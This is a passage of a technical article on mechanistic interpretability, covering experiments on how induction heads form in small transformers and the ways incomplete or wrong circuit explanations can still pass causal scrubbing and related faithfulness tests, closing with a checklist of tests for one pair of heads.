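| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The induction head's attention, fixed on the right label | Smooth decline with no plateau |
| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth decline |

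The researchers conclude that writing the address, matching it and copying the label are slow to learn together because each depends on the other two. They illustrate this with a toy model whose output is the product a × b × c. The gradient for a is proportional to b × c, so when all three are near zero, none can grow quickly. Fixing two at their final values lets the third improve smoothly.

The first-layer clamp imposes all three claims of the textbook account. For "A 0 B 1 A", the researchers computed the second layer's attention as if its input were "A A 0 B A", so each label's key came from the item before it and the last position's query came from its own token. They computed the values from the original sequence. The clamped network learned the task faster than usual, so the textbook wiring is sufficient for this task, even though the unclamped network with eight heads per layer also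 sends information to the values through other heads.

When the researchers clamped one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, the network learned a different solution to the task. It copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one.

The researchers clamp activations rather than weights because fixing the first layer's weights at those of a trained network led to quick learning only when the rest of the network started from the same random weights as that trained network. Networks trained from other starting points store the address in different directions of the residual stream, which the second layer then has to learn to read.

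Such experiments take little compute on small tasks. An ordinary training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so the researchers could retrain the network for every clamp.

### Adding MLP layers

Neither model described so far has MLPs. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer model, with one attention head and one MLP per layer, on ten-state Markov chains. When the training data came from 1,024 chains, the model learned to estimate transition probabilities from the context. The first head attended to the previous state, and the second attended to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, as in the textbook account.

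The researchers then tested the connections between these parts. They divided the model into 23 connections, treating the queries, keys and values of the attention heads separately. In each test, they replaced what one connection carried with its mean over a batch of 512 sequences and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. They kept the connections with large effects and replaced all the others at once. Then they checked whether adding or removing single connections helped.

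| Second head's input | Expected source | Source found |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Embedding of the current state | First MLP |
| Key | First attention head | First MLP |
| Value | Embedding of the attended state | First MLP |

The final circuit contains none of the three expected direct routes. The first head still fetches the previous state, but the first MLP reads it together with the current state and writes a new vector that depends on both. The second head uses that vector for its queries, keys and values. Gibson and colleagues describe this circuit and the expected one as functionally equivalent, since both let the model find what followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

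That seems right about the overall computation, but the intervention doesn't show what the MLP's vector contributes to each input. The query might depend only on the current state, or also on the one before it. Replacing a whole connection with its mean can't distinguish these possibilities. A causal scrubbing test could distinguish them by taking the query from another sequence with the same current state but a different previous one.

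The researchers replaced all connections outside the circuit and call the remaining divergence "reasonably low", on a scale where 1 is the divergence expected from a uniform guess. Removing any connection from the circuit made the predictions worse, and adding one helped little. This is good evidence that the circuit's connections are both needed and nearly sufficient.

When Gibson and colleagues removed the MLPs and simplified the model, the textbook routes reappeared. Their simplified second head has the same four token comparisons as the model of Muşat and colleagues, and again only the comparison between the current token and the first head's output grew during training. The two studies use different tasks, so their agreement is good evidence that small attention-only models with one head per layer tend to learn the textbook circuit.

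### A previous-token head without a lookup

The mechanism Gibson and colleagues find also depends on the number of chains in the training data. With 32 chains, the model could memorise every table of transition probabilities and needed the context only to identify the chain. The first head still attended to the previous state, but the second spread its attention over the whole sequence and did no matching. It averaged the first MLP's vectors into a summary of the chain, and the second MLP used this summary and the current state to predict the next state.

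To confirm this, the researchers took the second head's output on a sequence generated by one chain and substituted it into the model's run on a sequence generated by another. The model then predicted according to the first chain.

In these experiments, induction heads appeared only when there were more than about 94 chains. Between about 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the researchers expect the model to form an induction head first, then replace it with memorisation if training runs long enough. A model can therefore have a clear previous-token head and predict well without doing staged retrieval. Testing it on chains left out of the training data reveals memorisation, because a memorising model predicts them poorly.

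### Comparing the tests

| Model | Replacement | Key and query claims | Value claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head per layer, no MLPs | Sixteen of 19 weight parameters held at zero during training | Supported, with similar training loss | Supported, with similar training loss |
| Eight heads per layer, no MLPs | First-layer outputs set to zero | Supported together, with 99.32% accuracy | Fails, with 55% accuracy |
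| One head and one MLP per layer | Batch mean on each connection, then on all omitted ones | Direct routes replaced by the MLP | Direct route replaced by the MLP |

The two newer studies suggest that the failure of the value claim in 2024 depended on the architecture. When the only first-layer head is used to fetch the previous token, the values come directly from the embedding. Five spare heads or an MLP provide other routes, which the trained models use although the task doesn't require them. The web-text model also has spare first-layer heads, which carry extra copies of the current token to its induction heads.

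### Why success here does not carry over to web text

None of these scores can be compared with the 35% from causal scrubbing. Accuracy can hide large changes, because a prediction still counts as correct when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.99. The web-text studies measure loss, which would rise noticeably in that case.

The item-label task also doesn't require a model to determine whether to copy, because the query always has exactly one match and the label after it is always right. On web text, an induction head can find a match and still promote the wrong token, as head 1.5 did at the second "Newport".

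A longer address would not help in these tasks. Gibson and colleagues show that the best general predictor for their chains ignores everything before the current state, so training doesn't reward matching two or three states in a row. In the web-text model, by contrast, a window of three tokens explained noticeably more than a single token. The sequences in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* are simpler still, since they all have the same length and only the last prediction counts. The previous-token heads in that paper need to mark only the labels, and they didn't reliably copy labels forward to the items that followed.

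The synthetic models also have more than enough dimensions to keep the current and previous tokens apart. Ten states fit easily into the 64 dimensions that Gibson and colleagues use, even with a second copy of each state for the address. The simplified model of Muşat and colleagues guarantees the separation by design. A model of web text has tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions, so the token vectors have to overlap, and a head that matches one token will partly respond to others.

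Finally, the training data can determine whether an induction head forms. The same architecture learned to look up transitions when trained on 1,024 chains, and to recognise memorised chains when trained on 32. Both abilities help on web text, which contains new names that a model can only copy and common phrases that it can memorise. We therefore can't infer from a clean circuit on one synthetic dataset how much a model trained on web text relies on each.

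## How incomplete or wrong explanations pass, and how to catch them

Researchers can sometimes check an explanation of a small model trained on a synthetic task by reading the mechanism from the weights. For a model trained on web text, they rely almost entirely on the results of interventions, and an incomplete or wrong explanation can score well on those.

### Errors that cancel in the average

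If scrubbing raises the loss on one token by 0.2 and lowers it on another by 0.2, the average loss stays the same. The hypothesis then recovers 100% of the loss even though the scrubbed model predicts both tokens differently.

Scheurer and colleagues (2023) looked for false passes like this by running causal scrubbing on small artificial programs, where they knew the right explanation. Their first test found none. The program adds four random digits in a fixed order, ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3, and they wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the digits. With 10,000 resamples per hypothesis, the correct order had a squared error of zero, as did the order with x0 and x1 swapped, which describes the same computation. For the other orders, the error was larger and grew with the number of wrong steps. Shuffling the correct answers gave an error of 68.2, close to the 66 expected for two unrelated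 sums of four digits.

A hypothesis that gets the order of additions wrong fails because it permits swaps that change the answer. For the digits 4, 9, 6, 1, the program's first sum is 4 + 9 = 13. If the hypothesis is that the program adds x0 and x2 first, the test may replace the 13 with the first sum from the digits 7, 1, 3, 8, because 7 + 3 equals 4 + 6. The program's first sum for those digits is actually 7 + 1 = 8, so the swap lowers the final answer from 20 to 15.

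Cancellation appeared when the program made mistakes. In one example, the input is two random bits and the correct answer is 1 if they differ. The program always outputs the first bit. Under the false hypothesis that only the second bit matters, causal scrubbing picks the first bit at random.

| Second bit | Average error of the program | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
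| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scheurer and colleagues report this as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly, the percentage is undefined because shuffled answers also give an average error of 0.5, but the false hypothesis does leave the average error unchanged.

The other example uses a program that does better than chance. It adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its average absolute error is 2, compared with 6.0 for shuffled answers. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter. When scrubbing turns +1 into −1, the output falls by 2 and becomes correct. When scrubbing turns −1 into +1, the error grows to 4. Each happens in a quarter of the runs and the rest don't change, so the average error is still 2 and the score is 100%. If the program added correctly, the same false hypothesis would raise the average error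 from 0 to 1. The changes in error can cancel only if the model makes mistakes that scrubbing can undo, and a language model makes many of those on web text.

The check that needs the least compute is the average absolute change used in the proportion explained, since it takes no extra runs. In the last example it is 1, because half the runs change by 2. Grouping the examples by their last entry also helps, because the average error falls from 2 to 1 where that entry is +1 and rises from 2 to 3 where it is −1. For induction heads, the equivalent is to compare texts where copying the earlier successor is right with texts where it is wrong.

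Even the loss on each token doesn't show how the model divides probability among the wrong tokens. Suppose the model gives the correct token "ley" a probability of 0.80, "ary" 0.19 and "Pot" 0.01, and scrubbing swaps the last two probabilities. The loss on "ley" doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.53. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend average KL divergence as a measure that avoids cancellation across examples. It requires comparing probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of one token, but again it needs no extra runs.

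### The objection from noise

Causal scrubbing compares averages because per-example scores penalise an explanation for leaving out noise. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a randomly initialised model, which does nothing interesting, yet an explanation that reproduced each of its outputs would have to include nearly all of its weights. Trained models have noise too, because features that share dimensions interfere with one another. An explanation can be right about why the model does well without predicting on which tokens this interference will make the model do worse.

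A reader of the appendix objected with an example in which a network has learned a sine curve, but the experimenter tests it on data where the right answer is always 0. A hypothesis that turns the network's output into a cosine has the same average squared error, so it recovers 100% of the performance. The reply was that the measure should fit the question. To explain why the output looks like a sine curve, the experimenter should measure its distance from a sine curve. Squared error is suited to explaining why the network does as badly as it does on this data.

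Both sides are partly right, and reporting both scores takes almost no extra work. If the average score is high and the per-example score is low, the next step is to check what the changes depend on. If they are noise, they should look unrelated to anything the hypothesis leaves out. In the example with the last entry of +1 or −1, the changes depend entirely on the number that the hypothesis ignores.

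Changing the measure doesn't always correct a misleading faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes pairs of equally large circuits in which the one with the better score reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well. This happened with KL divergence, logit differences and probability differences. The paper attributes the problem to the intervention, which tests a circuit while the rest of the model carries altered activations.

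### Enough heads, but not all of them

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate redundancy with identical voters who decide an outcome by majority. Any three out of five voters are enough, so an explanation that names only three scores 100% and the other two look unimportant.

Testing the complement, by giving the three named voters the counterfactual input and leaving the other two alone, can fail to catch this. If the counterfactual makes the three vote the other way, they outvote the two and the result changes. The three then look necessary as well as sufficient, although nothing distinguishes them from the others.

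Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test for GPT-2 that does expose the problem. The experimenter removes the same components from the explanation and from the whole model, then compares the results. In the table, voters 1, 2 and 3 form the explanation, and "removing" a voter means giving it a counterfactual input that reverses its vote.

| Voters removed | Original votes left in the explanation | Original votes left in the model | Outcome in each |
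|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Unchanged in both |
| 1 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Reversed in the explanation only |
| 1 and 2 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Reversed in the explanation only |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Reversed in both |

The model still works after losing two voters, but the explanation fails after losing one. Two heads have only four subsets, which are easy to check, but the 26 heads in GPT-2's circuit for names have about 67 million, so experimenters have to choose which ones to test. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) removed whole groups of heads in a study of off-by-one addition, where the examples in the prompt give sums that are one too high. Removing all the previous-token heads, or all of what the paper calls function induction heads, made both the circuit and the full model return to ordinary addition, such as 3 + 3 = 6. The circuit passed on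 those two subsets, but removing a smaller subset might still show a difference between it and the model.

Testing the complement works better when either of two routes can produce the behaviour alone. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for small groups of neurons behind 16 predictions on simple story prompts. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 groups reproduced at least 95% of the target token's probability, but ablating the group reduced that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. At least three groups were therefore sufficient but not fully necessary, which the paper interprets as a sign of redundant pathways. The check requires one more ablation per group.

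### Leaving out the heads that suppress copying

An explanation can also do well because it leaves out two components with opposite effects. Suppose three heads affect the logit difference between a copied token and the only alternative. Heads A and B raise it by 2 and 1, respectively. Head S lowers it, slightly when copying is right and strongly when copying is wrong.

| | Copying is right | Copying is wrong |
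|---|---|---|
| Heads A and B | +3 | +3 |
| Head S | −1 | −4 |
| Whole model | +2 (loss 0.13) | −1 (loss 0.31) |
| Head A alone | +2 (loss 0.13) | +2 (loss 2.13) |

On text where copying is right, an explanation that includes only head A is indistinguishable from the model. *Causal scrubbing* gives a real example from GPT-2, where some heads work against the heads that copy the answer in the Mary and John task. Ignoring these opposing heads makes the copying heads seem like a more complete explanation than they are.

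Comparing outputs one by one doesn't help here, because they agree on every text where copying is right. The discussion under the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the extreme case, a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation with one sine term matches the output for every x but misses two of the three components.

A score above 100% can be a sign that the circuit is incomplete. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model, while a random set of the same size did far worse. The paper attributes this to some late heads outside the circuit that lower the model's performance. But if the circuit had also lacked some helpful heads, the two omissions might have offset each other and brought the score to almost exactly 100%.

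To find suppressing heads, an experimenter can ablate each omitted head in the otherwise intact model and record improvements as well as damage. In the example, removing B lowers the copy's advantage from 2 to 1, and removing S raises it to 3. A two-head explanation of the two-layer model omits 14 heads, so this takes 14 ablations. The experimenter should also score texts where copying is wrong separately, although each subset's score is less precise because it covers fewer tokens.

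### When resampling improves the model

Lost correlations can have the same effect as a missing suppressor. Suppose two paths each add the same random error, +1 or −1, to a model's answer. The total error is +2 or −2, so its square is always 4. If causal scrubbing draws the two errors from different texts, they cancel half the time and the average squared error falls to 2. An explanation could then leave out something useful, raising the average by 2, and still match the original model's average squared error of 4.

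*Causal scrubbing* gives a more dramatic example, a game in which a model can guess one bit of a number's hash or answer "I don't know". The model cannot compute hashes. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses and earns 0.5 on average. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and earns nothing. If half the rounds are easy, it averages 0.25 points overall.

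Now suppose the hypothesis is that the model gives its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. For a hard round whose correct answer is 1, causal scrubbing may use any round where the hypothesised output is 1. Half of these are easy rounds in which the model guessed 1, so the scrubbed model gives the correct answer and scores 10 half the time. It averages 5 in hard rounds and 0.25 in easy ones, or 2.625 overall. This is more than ten times the original model's average, even though the hypothesis is false.

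The information leaks in because the hypothesised feature uses the correct answer. An induction experiment could make the same mistake by describing the induction head's output as "the token that comes next" instead of "the token after the earlier copy". On a text where copying gives the wrong answer, scrubbing could then replace the head's output with its output from another text that has the same next token but where copying gives the right answer.

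The proposed remedy is to have a second person, the adversary, add whatever details to the hypothesis change its score most. A large change means the hypothesis left out something important. In the game, the adversary would require replacements to come from rounds of the same difficulty, which brings the average back to 0.25. For the correlated errors, the adversary would require both paths to use the same text, which restores the squared error to 4.

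This works when the two hypotheses can share one version of the computation. The researchers didn't know how to combine the hypotheses when the adversary rewrites the computation in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis, and they call this a serious problem. The search can also take a lot of computation, since there are many possible details to add.

### Looking at the worst cases

A simpler adversarial check keeps the claim fixed and looks for the inputs where it does worst. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits this way. One handles the Mary and John task, the greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each circuit, they measured the KL divergence between the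 model's and the circuit's outputs on all million pairings of 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement texts.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The inputs on which a circuit does worst can suggest what it is missing. For the Mary and John circuit, these inputs often involve a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suspect that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement text. That text has a parameter called "file", which the circuit wrongly predicted. The greater-than circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

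The means are also high. If the model is certain of a token to which the circuit gives a probability of 0.6%, the KL divergence is 5.15. The means are high partly because the replacement texts here could differ in the object and the place, while the original dataset changed only the names. This test is therefore stricter than the one for which earlier researchers built the circuits.

Rare failures take more samples to find. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to serve as an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. An upper bound on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples.

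Searching for failures also biases the average, because the sample now contains too many of them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) corrects this by weighting each case by its probability under the original sampling rule divided by its probability under the search. A case that makes up 1% of ordinary draws but 50% of the search's draws gets a weight of 0.02.

### Features that always coincide

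The usual induction test repeats a block of N random tokens once, so the token to copy is always N − 1 positions back. A head that always attended N − 1 positions back would get a perfect induction score without matching any tokens. Causal scrubbing on this text couldn't distinguish that head from one that matches tokens, because both would attend to the same position. Varying the block length distinguishes them and takes little extra work.

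A hypothesis that names the wrong feature can still pass if that feature usually agrees with the one the model uses. Suppose that two yes-or-no features are each true half the time and agree on 95% of texts. If the model uses one and the hypothesis names the other, a permitted swap still preserves the feature the model uses 90.5% of the time, and the remaining swaps may barely affect the score. Testing on texts where the features differ can catch the error, but these texts can be rare, and ones written for the purpose may be unnatural.

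*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gives a current example of separating features. The prompts contain groups of three tokens that follow a rule, such as ABA, in which the last token repeats the first, and the model has to complete the final group. Wessel tested whether what the paper calls symbolic induction heads carry the rule by patching their outputs from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one.

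The improvement could come from the particular tokens instead, because the two prompts share some. Wessel's shuffled-token control therefore takes the activations from a prompt with the same rule but entirely different tokens. Another control patches randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. Accuracy on the ABA rule was as follows:

| Model | No patching | Shared tokens | Shuffled tokens | Random heads |
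|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the whole improvement remains when the tokens change, so the heads seem to carry the rule itself. In Gemma and Qwen, 69% and 52% of it remains, which suggests that the heads also carry some information about the tokens. Random heads raised Llama's accuracy by seven points, so some of its improvement may not be specific to the circuit.

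In the appendix, Wessel requires the result with shared tokens to beat both controls before crediting the circuit. In Llama it only ties with the shuffled-token control, yet Wessel reasonably treats the tie as support for an abstract rule. Which result counts as a pass depends on the claim. For a previous-token head, the lookup should instead fail when the head's output comes from a text with repeats in the same places but different tokens. A successful lookup would suggest that the head marks positions, not tokens.

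### Claims too vague to fail

Scheurer and colleagues also tested a program that takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x0 < 1/x1. The hypothesis that it checks whether x0 > x1 had a scrubbed loss of zero. This hypothesis predicts the output correctly for those digits, but the program never compares them directly. For inputs outside the tested data, such as x0 = 2 and x1 = −1, the hypothesis can give "yes" when the program gives "no".

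A claim about a whole group of components is consistent with any algorithm that produces the same outputs on the test data. For example, the claim that a model's two layers together copy the token after an earlier match is true of both the textbook mechanism and the one in which an earlier head passes on a position. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out the extreme case, in which a single variable stands for everything the model computes. Such an explanation fits any model, so it provides no information about a particular one.

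Making the claim more specific helps if the competing algorithms produce different intermediate results, though it also reduces the number of texts that qualify for each swap. Causal scrubbing could distinguish most of the 24 orders of addition because each order groups the digits differently. It could not distinguish an activation that holds x0 from one that holds 1/x0, because two inputs have the same x0 exactly when they have the same 1/x0.

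Even detailed explanations may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions, so that researchers could list every candidate explanation, and found that incompatible explanations passed the same tests.

### Explanations fitted to the test text

Researchers usually revise an explanation after seeing its score, so some of the improvement may be luck. If sampling error shifts each score independently by about three points, the luckiest of 729 equally good explanations would score about nine points too high. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* first tested a smaller set of heads that did no better than a random set or no heads at all, then enlarged it. A circuit found this way needs a test on prompts that the researchers didn't use to choose it. The paper includes this test as a separate kind of completeness.

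Asiaee gives a simple rule for how many runs such a test needs. For a score between 0 and 1, n runs estimate the mean to within ε with confidence 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, an estimate accurate to within five percentage points takes 738 runs, and one accurate to within one point takes 18,445. The rule applies only if the experimenter fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs wider margins, which Asiaee also derives.

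*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the search for an explanation on networks with randomised weights, to test whether it finds equally convincing explanations in networks that have learned nothing. If the real network's explanation scores higher than those from 99 random networks, the p-value is (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. This requires running the search 100 times, including once on the real network.

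### A checklist for one pair of heads

One hypothesis is that, in the two-layer model, head 0.0 marks "ley" with the token before it, and head 1.6 matches that mark against the current token and copies "ley". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim like this needs predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure. The experimenter should therefore choose the texts, replacements and thresholds before running the experiment. The thresholds below are only examples.

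If the hypothesis failed one of the first four tests, that would rule out part of the proposed mechanism. Failing a later test could leave the link between the heads intact but rule out the claim that the link explains what head 1.6 does, or that this pair alone performs the model's induction. The textbook account of both induction heads recovered only 35% of the loss, so the version for head 1.6 would probably fail the fifth test.

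| Test | Result that would reject the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeat random blocks of several lengths. | Head 0.0 doesn't attend mainly to the preceding token, or head 1.6 attends a fixed distance back. |
| 2. Change the first "urs" in a copy of the text, and patch only what head 0.0 sends from that copy to head 1.6's key at "ley". Repeat with the other seven first-layer heads. | Attention to "ley" barely falls, or falls as much for several other heads. |
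| 3. Take head 0.0's contribution to the keys from a text with different tokens but repeats in the same places. Then take its contribution at "ley" from a text that shares only the "urs" at position 2. | Attention stays on "ley" in the first case, or leaves it in the second. |
| 4. Give head 1.6 a query for "Pot" in a text that also contains "Potter". Separately, replace the embedding of "ley" in the value. | Attention doesn't move to "ter", or head 1.6 still promotes "ley" after its value has changed. |
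| 5. On filtered web text, keep only the three named paths into head 1.6. Use the loss with head 1.6 ablated as the baseline. | The hypothesis recovers less than 80% of the loss. |
| 6. Compute the change on each token, and compare texts where copying is right with texts where it is wrong. | The loss rises in one group and falls in the other by more than sampling error. |
| 7. Restore the 24 omitted sources of head 1.6's inputs one at a time, eight for each input. | Any of them moves the score by more than five points in either direction. |
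| 8. Ablate head 1.6 in the otherwise intact model. | The model still copies well, so this pair does not carry its induction alone. |
| 9. Read the 1% of tokens with the largest KL divergence. | The failures share a feature that the hypothesis leaves out. |
| 10. Repeat tests 5 to 7 once on new text. | The score falls below 80%, or a failure appears that the first set of texts did not show. |
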